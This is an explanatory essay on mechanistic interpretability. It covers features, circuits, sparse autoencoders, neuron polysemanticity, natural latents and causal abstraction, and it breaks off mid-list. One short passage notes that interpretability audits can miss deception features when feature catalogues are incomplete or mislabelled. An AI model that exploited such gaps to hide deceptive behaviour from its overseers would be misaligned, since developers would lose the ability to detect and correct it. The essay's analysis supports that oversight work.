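# What an explanation of a neural network must contain beyond its internal features

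## Networks, features, circuits, and what is asked of an explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step on a set of examples until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. The finished network may then classify photographs, play Go or continue a piece of text. Its developers chose the training procedure and the overall design, but they generally cannot say what steps the network takes to get from an input to an output. Interpretability research tries to find those steps. In its mechanistic branch, researchers examine the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, change some of them, and observe the effects.

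Much of this work has looked for features, which are internal patterns that represent something, and circuits, which are the parts of a network that produce some behaviour. One hope has been that finding enough of them would explain the network. Whether they would be enough depends on what an explanation must provide, and researchers disagree about that.

### Layers, neurons, directions and attention heads

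A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The numbers that the network computes at an internal point for a given input are its activations there. A neuron is one position in such a list. Typically it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, with weights of 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 1, inputs of 4 and 1 give an activation of 1, and inputs of 4 and 2 give 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

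The activations of a layer are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed coefficient. To measure how strongly a set of activations lies along the direction, we multiply each activation by its neuron's coefficient and add the products. For two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of (3, 4) score 5 and activations of (4, −3) score 0, even though the first neuron is more active in the second case.

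Researchers turned to directions because single neurons proved hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and blocks of neurons transform the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the total at any layer is the starting values plus everything that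 earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

### Features, circuits and a patch that changes an answer

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that someone takes to represent something, such as a concept or a property of the input. In practice it is usually a direction in activation space. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that writers use "feature" both for the internal part and for the thing in the world it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It helps to distinguish the two. A unit is whatever a description treats as one part, such as a neuron, a direction or an attention head. A label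 is the wording a person or machine attaches to a unit to say what it represents.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test such claims with interventions, in which they change an internal value and observe the effect downstream. Patching is an intervention that replaces an activation with another value, such as zero, an average, or the activation from a different input.

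*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's neurons, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. They found that the Dallas features influenced a group of Texas features, which in turn influenced the output. They then used a matching prompt about Oakland to find the features active for California. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California group, the model output "Sacramento".

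Weaker interventions supported the two-step account. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and suppressing the group that promotes naming a capital made it output things that are not capitals. The researchers also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

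### Why the weights do not explain

Anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight, rerun any computation exactly, and change any internal value. A physiologist studying a living brain has no comparable access. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted early, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, that the weights and elementary operations describe a network completely, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how a trained network tells a cat from a dog.

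In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe what they call the straightforward explanation, a list of every arithmetic operation that a network f performs on an input x to reach its output y. The list is complete, and it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. But it is a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, so a good explanation evidently has to be more than complete and correct.

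Lillicrap and Kording argued that trained networks are hard to understand because their descriptions are too long. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and someone who learns them understands how to play. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. Researchers had been unable to compress image-recognition networks of the time below roughly 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that much of what a capable network holds is detail about the world that has no short description, and they advised studying how networks learn instead of what they end up containing. Later work has found short descriptions for some pieces of some computations, including the Texas step, but not for a whole language model. A short description is also not enough by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi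 note that a zip file does not obviously teach anyone more than the original file.

### The compiled program

In June 2022, Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* suggested what a better description might look like by comparing interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the program's meaning from those instructions alone. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

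The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, so nobody could understand a program or a neural network by tabulating what it does in each case. Reverse engineers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description that covers every case. A network's weights are also finite, but a reader cannot interpret a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent, just as a reader cannot interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y hold. Olah concluded that splitting the activations into separately understandable variables is arguably the central task of the field.

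The parallel between reverse engineering a program and interpreting a neural network weakens when it comes to names. A programmer names a variable and intends it to hold, say, a tax rate. The compiler may discard the name, but a reverse engineer who guesses "tax rate" is still right or wrong about what the programmer intended. Olah noted that reverse engineers must work without names, and that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program's operations use it. In a network, no one named the units or decided what they should represent. An interpreter can find out what makes a unit active and what it changes downstream, but must then supply the label.

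### The hope of a complete catalogue

If finding the variables is the central task, it is tempting to think that finding all of them would finish the job. This is the strong feature hypothesis: a large enough catalogue of labelled features would be a complete description of the network. It rests on a claim about form, namely that everything a network represents takes the shape of a direction, so that the activations h for an input x are approximately a weighted sum,

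h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α says how strongly that feature is present. It also rests on a claim about content: each direction stands for a single thing that a person can understand in isolation. Were both true, checking a model for safety could become a kind of inspection, in which auditors go down the catalogue and look for anything dangerous.

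There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that many concepts have linear representations. Researchers can read concepts off activations with simple linear tests and can shift a model's behaviour by adding a direction. The evidence for the strong claim is much worse. Barez and colleagues list nonlinear interactions between features, algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

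Critics also doubt that the world comes divided into simple concepts for a network to represent. For example, "bird" could be one feature or a bundle of features such as "sparrow" and "heron". Olah met the same difficulty when he tried to define a feature. If any function of the input qualifies, a detector for cars and cats together is as much a feature as a detector for cars, and he wanted a definition that distinguished the two. Without one, it is unclear when a dictionary of features is complete. If a network represents ten colours and ten shapes separately, twenty entries are enough to describe them, but a larger dictionary can list the hundred coloured shapes instead. A dictionary with one entry for every training example would be very precise but would not help anyone understand the network.

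Other doubts concern what a catalogue of features would miss. Some variables make sense only inside a computation. A program's loop counter, which tracks how many times a step has been repeated, corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network may contain similar units, and an interpreter who looks only at the texts that activate them would struggle to label them. A system may also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may prefer one move because the positions that follow from it score better on average, with no internal variable that holds the reason. Identifying a feature can also leave open how the model computes it. A model with a feature for Greek text might recognise the alphabet or something about the grammar.

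These objections matter most for claims that something is absent. If interventions confirm that a feature tracks deception, that is a real finding whether or not the hypothesis is true. But finding no dangerous features shows little unless the catalogue of features is complete and every feature means what its label suggests.

Even a perfect catalogue of features would leave out how they combine. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, give the example of a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two numbers or multiplies them, so if the numbers are 2 and 3, they cannot tell whether the answer is 5 or 6. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about language models, so they trace the connections between features as well as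 the features themselves.

### What else an explanation needs

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents the usual method for reverse engineering a network in three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and test the descriptions. This method leaves several choices implicit. The Dallas example shows where they arise.

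| Ingredient | The question | In the Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | What counts as one part, and why? | Learned features, which the researchers grouped by hand |
| Mapping to an algorithm | Which procedure does the network carry out, and which part does which step? | Find the state, then find its capital |
| Meaning | What does each part stand for? | The label "Texas", based on texts that activate the features |
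| Target | Which behaviour, on which inputs, in contrast to what? | Why "Austin" and not another capital, on one prompt |
| Evidence | What would show the account to be wrong? | Suppressing and swapping groups in the original model |
| Audience | Who has to be able to follow it? | Readers who know what a feature is |
| Purpose | What is it for? | To learn whether the model reasons in steps or recalls a sentence |

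Some definitions include the last two rows. Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

Two views differ on how much an explanation's audience and purpose should matter. The explanatory view, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, holds that a trained network already contains its own explanation in the computations it performs over its learned representations, and that research extracts this explanation. An interpreter's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer, so matching the final output is not enough. The pragmatic view holds that an explanation is good or bad only relative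 to a question, an audience or a use. Williams and colleagues accordingly reject the search for "One True Decomposition" and would judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

The pragmatic view is a thesis about explanation, and one can hold it without joining the research programme that Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). His team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse engineering for work that it can check on concrete safety tasks. The two views also overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which denies that a network has a single correct explanation, concedes that a researcher could still choose the terms of the inquiry so that a favoured account wins. *Causality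 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness, with researchers claiming success on easy tests and avoiding harder questions about generalisation. Both camps can accept the Texas swap as good evidence, but they disagree about whether it reveals a step that belongs to the network regardless of who studies it, or supports a description that suits people who want to predict and change the answer.

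## How the units of description are chosen

Before Lindsey and colleagues could trace the step through Texas, they had to choose a list of the model's parts. They used learned features, which they partly grouped by hand. A team that started from the same weights but worked with neurons, or with a smaller dictionary, would have had a different list. The division of the weights into layers, neurons and attention heads reflects engineering choices and doesn't show where one meaningful part ends and the next begins. Researchers have proposed several kinds of unit, and some have tested whether independent attempts produce the same ones.

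### What each candidate assumes

Neurons have the best claim to be parts of the network itself, because the layer's nonlinear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero, acts on each neuron separately. If we described the layer along rotated axes, each new axis would mix several neurons, and the step would no longer act on one axis at a time. But a researcher who uses neurons as units also has to assume that each one does a job that makes sense alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to doubt this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data that had more features than the networks had dimensions. When the features were rarely present together, the networks stored the extra ones in overlapping directions, for instance five features as the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space.

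Researchers can also use linear directions in activation space as units, instead of individual neurons, by assuming that each concept has its own direction. But the space contains infinitely many directions, and in the residual stream no nonlinear step singles any of them out. One way to choose a direction is to start from a concept, collect inputs with and without it, and find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. This method can only find directions for concepts the researcher already had in mind.

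A training procedure finds dictionary elements by searching for directions without a list of concepts, on the assumption that only a few directions are active at a time. Attention heads, which are common in circuit diagrams, come from the architecture. A researcher who assigns one job to each head assumes that the network's jobs are divided the same way the designers divided its computation for efficiency.

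Some newer candidates for the unit of description are not single directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, which introduces the work of Lee Sharkey at the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that in some networks the representations of the seven days of the week lie in one plane, and a rotation in that plane turns each day into the next. A list of seven separate directions would omit this arrangement. Sharkey's team decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects to need several tools at once, with small subspaces for the residual stream and weight decomposition for attention. He considers the blocks of neurons fairly tractable as they are.

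Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers cannot see features directly and posit them to explain the network's observed behaviour. On this view, choosing a method commits a researcher to a theory of what features are like. Using a sparse autoencoder, for example, means assuming that features are linearly accessible, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi decline to assume for features in general. This matters because the method's output cannot confirm the theory. An autoencoder trained on activations in which the weekdays form a circle will still return a set of directions, as many as the researcher specified.

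### How a sparse autoencoder makes its units

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x at one site in a network, a list of n numbers, and converts them into a longer list f of m numbers, one for each entry in its dictionary:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned constants, and σ is a function that prevents negative values and sets most of the results to zero. A second step rebuilds the activations from that list:

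x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is the direction that belongs to one entry, and each f is how strongly the entry is active. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions, over the activations from a large body of text, to make this total small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S(f), is a penalty that grows with the number of active entries or with how strongly they activate. The researcher sets its weight, λ. A higher λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

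A small example shows why the penalty decides what the units are. A dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations to be rebuilt are (3, 4). The first two entries rebuild them exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so by itself with strength 5. Reconstruction error is therefore zero for both solutions, and only the penalty distinguishes them. If S adds up the strengths, it is 7 for the first solution and 5 for the second, so the autoencoder will use the third entry, regardless of whether the network computed one quantity or two.

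Variants of the method differ in the activation function σ and the sparsity penalty S. Early sparse autoencoders set negative values to zero and used an L1 penalty on the sum of the strengths, which also weakens entries that belong in the reconstruction. TopK autoencoders keep the k strongest entries for each input and set all others to zero. They need no penalty, but they assume that a comma and a rare technical term need the same number of features. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each entry, set values below it to zero, and leave the rest unchanged. The number of active entries can then vary between inputs, but this assumes that activity below the threshold is noise rather than a faint trace of the feature.

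*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a general limit that applies to all of these methods. If two true features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. One entry that points along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the activations as well as two entries do, and is sparser.

### The same data with a different seed

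If a dictionary's entries were the network's own parts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the weights' starting values.

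The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their entries first. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect each entry, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test the two autoencoders shared 42% of their entries. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

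Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each entry and scored the description by how well it picked out the texts that activate the entry. Shared entries scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored very well. One, with a score of 0.865 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The entry matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder would have had no close counterpart to the citation entry and no sign that anything was missing.

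The share of entries without a match fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's entries still had no match in any of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

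The strongest evidence that different seeds find the same entries comes from autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used this penalty and smaller dictionaries, found that different seeds shared more than 90% of entries, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK. So some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the type of autoencoder. Still, agreement between L1 runs is weak evidence that the shared entries belong to the network, because a penalty that favours a certain kind of entry will favour it on every run.

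### A dictionary of a different size

Dictionary size is a second choice that the network does not determine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by adding entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an added entry reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary had missed something. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the new entry counted it twice. They used eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

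Larger dictionaries contained new entries as well as finer versions of old ones, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some entries in the larger dictionaries also each resembled several entries in the smaller ones, which suggested that the larger dictionaries had merged units as well as split them.

The L1 penalty encourages merging. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. With two separate entries, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" entry of length 1, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activations with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. A dictionary with room for all the combinations will therefore tend to list them, even if colour and shape vary independently.

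Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to see whether those directions were sums of a few simpler ones. Often they were, and the pieces made sense. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that the entry is not atomic, but much weaker evidence that the pieces are, because the second autoencoder is also trained to favor sparse sums and would break up the pieces too if it were trained on them. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

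### Cats, cars and V shapes

Much of the case for dictionaries rested on the belief that neurons make poor units. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that this neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that these did not share some subtle feature, since images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They also described a clean car detector whose output the next layer spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. If networks combined unrelated concepts in this way, anyone who wanted to interpret them would first have to separate the concepts.

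On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the 2020 authors and now at Goodfire, withdrew this reading in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argued that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables too, but that a dobermann's face does not activate it. Cammarata also counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects, which would account for the spread-out car detector too.

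These extra images are the best part of the argument, because "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table and "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" does not. But HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October made clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. This claim is more modest than the one that drew the headlines. How much more modest depends on how strongly the neuron responds to a plain V with no animal or vehicle in the image.

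Cammarata proposes that a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes at length Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron, its poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4%. For GPT-2 XL, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons, but Mowshowitz points out that the old and new figures do not measure the same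 thing. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and has promised a technical companion paper.

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Cammarata counts a neuron with unrelated meanings at its positive and negative ends as two clean poles, and treats "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" rather than a separate meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead sorts the contexts that activate a neuron into clusters and explains each cluster separately, so a neuron active for both causation and the use of prepositions gets two explanations. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

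Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found a good description of it. Some apparently good descriptions could also reflect the observer more than the neuron. In Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an imaginary neuron responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which come from Italy. A clever enough interpreter could find something in common among the items on many such lists. A label is justified only if it correctly predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, including inputs that should not activate it.

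Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. This weakens one reason for preferring a dictionary. Unlike dictionary features, neurons are also the same for everyone who examines the network, whatever random seed they use. Observers can still disagree about a neuron's label, as the cat and car neuron shows, but they are labelling the same object. A list of neurons is still not a full account. Nanda worries, in Hindustan Times, that a neuron with a harmless meaning may take part in something harmful when it fires together with others.

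### Units that any observer would need

Agreement on neurons comes from the architecture, and two networks with different architectures have no neurons in common. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make a more ambitious case for shared units that starts from the data. They begin with identifiability theory, the study of when observations determine the hidden quantities behind them. Under the theory's assumptions, a network trained to classify recovers the true underlying features up to a linear transformation, so different networks hold the same information, mixed in different ways. Sparse coding then has to undo the mixing by using sparsity to find the individual axes, and this is the step at which Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders diverged.

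John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of abstraction, avoid the appeal to sparsity in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents that make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers and does not observe. They ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The answer involves two conditions on a variable:

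- **Mediation.** Once the variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that learning one gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

A variable is a natural latent if the parts of a system are independent given that variable and each part is enough to determine it. Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 2,000 times. Given the kind of coin, the first thousand flips and the second thousand are independent, and either thousand reveals the kind almost with certainty. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

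Now let agent A have any variable that satisfies mediation, and agent B any variable that satisfies redundancy. B's variable can be worked out from X₁ and, separately, from X₂, and the two answers always agree. But given A's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and quantities computed from independent sources can agree every time only if they do not vary. So B's variable is fixed once A's is known. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion does too:

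H(B | A) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | A) + H(B | X₁) + H(B | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about B's variable that remains after learning A's. The first term on the right is the dependence that A's variable leaves between the two parts, and the other two are the uncertainty about B's variable after seeing each part alone. In the coin example all three are close to zero, so any agent whose latent variable accounts for the link between the two halves must encode which kind of coin it was, whatever its other concepts are. Two natural latents over the same parts each determine the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further constraints, no weaker conditions guarantee that one agent's variable determines another's in this way.

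This result answers the suspicion that units of description depend entirely on the observer. Many patches of a photograph of a cat are each enough to show that it is a cat, so "cat" is a plausible natural latent for both a person and an image classifier. However, the guarantee requires both observers to make the same predictions and divide the observations into the same parts, and it requires the network to have variables that mediate between those parts. A telephone number that appears once in a text fails the redundancy condition, because no other part of the text reveals it, but a model may still need to store it.

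The theorem also guarantees only that one variable is a function of another. That function may be very complicated and may draw on every neuron in a layer, and how much freedom to allow in such translations is a separate problem. Even simple translations leave the choice of units open. If colour and shape are both natural latents in some collection of pictures, a dictionary of separate colours and shapes encodes them, and so does a dictionary of coloured shapes. Wentworth and Lorell's result applies equally to both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

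## Whether a network's computation depends on who describes it

Lindsey and colleagues claimed that Claude 3.5 Haiku has units for Texas and also that it carries out a procedure, finding the state and then its capital. To claim that a network carries out a procedure, someone has to choose how to match the steps of an algorithm to values inside the network. If any matching were allowed, the claim would be empty, because an interpreter could match the network to almost any algorithm. Philosophers raised this worry about ordinary objects and brains long before researchers encountered it in trained networks.

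### The rock and the wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program consisting of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam described a way to match a rock's physical states to the steps of a program. The program alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through one set of conditions in the first minute, called s₁, another in the second, called s₂, and so on up to s₇. If a is defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂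 or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through abababa, which matches the program step for step. The same method works for any other sequence of states. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002) gives a looser version, in which the wall behind Searle runs the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the program, whereas a program's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. If A leads to B, then the system must move from a to b however it came to be in a. The rock fails this requirement, because in slightly different weather it might have gone from a to some condition other than b. The program may also have a state C that leads to D. Putnam's method assigns no physical condition to C unless the program happens to visit it, so the match leaves out what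 the rock would do in that state.

Chalmers then showed that this reply isn't enough for programs without inputs. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which moves reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's successive states to a run of the program from one starting point. With the dial at 2, we match them to a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until every program state has a match. The rock then satisfies all the program's rules, including those for states it never enters. Chalmers concluded that implementation should be defined using programs whose states have several components. A separate part of the physical system must then carry each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

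This rules out the rock, but Oron Shagrir argues that even under strict theories of implementation, one system can implement several different complex automata at once. Searle accepts that a tighter definition, with causal relations between program states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks that being a computational state would still not be a physical property like mass, because someone has to treat the physical state as a symbol.

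### Changing the network and changing the algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns the requirement about causes into a definition that researchers can test on a neural network. The definition uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Running the model means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and an algorithm is usually a causal model with far fewer variables.

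An intervention changes one or more of the rules. In the simplest case, it replaces a rule with a constant, so the variable keeps a chosen value whatever happens upstream. Patching is an intervention of this kind.

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, we need two maps. One, τ, converts the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is that for every intervention i in an agreed set,

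τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

We can intervene on the network, run it, and convert the result into the algorithm's terms. We can also convert the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm, and run that. If the two results always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The Texas experiment tested one instance of this. Changing the U.S. state represented inside the network changed its answer as the algorithm predicts.

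The most direct way to build the maps is to divide the network's variables into groups, match each group to one variable of the algorithm, and ignore any variables left over. Geiger and colleagues call the result a constructive abstraction. In a small network they designed by hand, two units compare the inputs x₁ and x₂. One unit computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and the other computes max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Inputs of 3 and 1 give (2, 0), inputs of 1 and 3 give (0, 2), and inputs of 3 and 3 give (0, 0). A zero in one unit is not enough to determine whether the inputs match, because each unit is zero in two of the three cases. But the two units have equal values exactly when the inputs are equal, so as a group they correspond to an algorithm's variable for "these two are the same".

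### Two circuits for "are these two pairs alike?"

Psychologists have long used a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Geiger and colleagues use this task to show how much depends on the choice of maps.

Let 1 mean yes and 0 mean no, and let agree(u, v) be 1 when u and v are equal and 0 otherwise. P represents whether the first pair matches, Q represents whether the second pair matches, and R is the final answer, so R = agree(P, Q).

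| First pair | Second pair | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two-comparison circuit stores P and Q, then outputs agree(P, Q). The early-answer circuit stores P and R. It computes R from all four objects in a single step, then copies it to the output. Both circuits give the correct answer in every case.

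An ordinary intervention can distinguish the two circuits. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so that the correct answer is 0. If we overwrite P with 0, the two-comparison circuit outputs 1, because P and Q are now both 0. The early-answer circuit still outputs 0, because its output depends only on R. By this test, the two circuits run different algorithms.

But we can compute Q from the early-answer circuit's stored values, P and R, because agree(P, R) equals Q in every row of the table. We can therefore recode (P, R) as (P, Q). This loses nothing, because applying the same operation again recovers R. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible recoding of this kind a translation. After the translation, the early-answer circuit is the two-comparison circuit, and the condition for causal abstraction holds.

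Setting P to 1 takes a more complicated intervention in the early-answer circuit than in the two-comparison circuit. In the two-comparison circuit, we overwrite one value. The matching intervention on the early-answer circuit sets P to 1 and also rewires the circuit, replacing the rule for R so that R depends only on whether the second pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A system implements an algorithm if, after some translation from that class, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system. The early-answer circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm if the class contains every reversible recoding, but not if it contains no recodings or only linear ones. Linear recodings fail because no weighted sum of P and R, even with a constant added, gives Q in all four rows.

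Forbidding all translations would be too strict for trained networks, which tend to spread a variable over many neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task and looked for groups of neurons that corresponded to P and Q, but found none. When they rotated a layer's activation space, which is a linear translation, they found that the network did implement the two-comparison algorithm.

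### When every recoding is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the class of translations has no limits. They proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The assumptions are:

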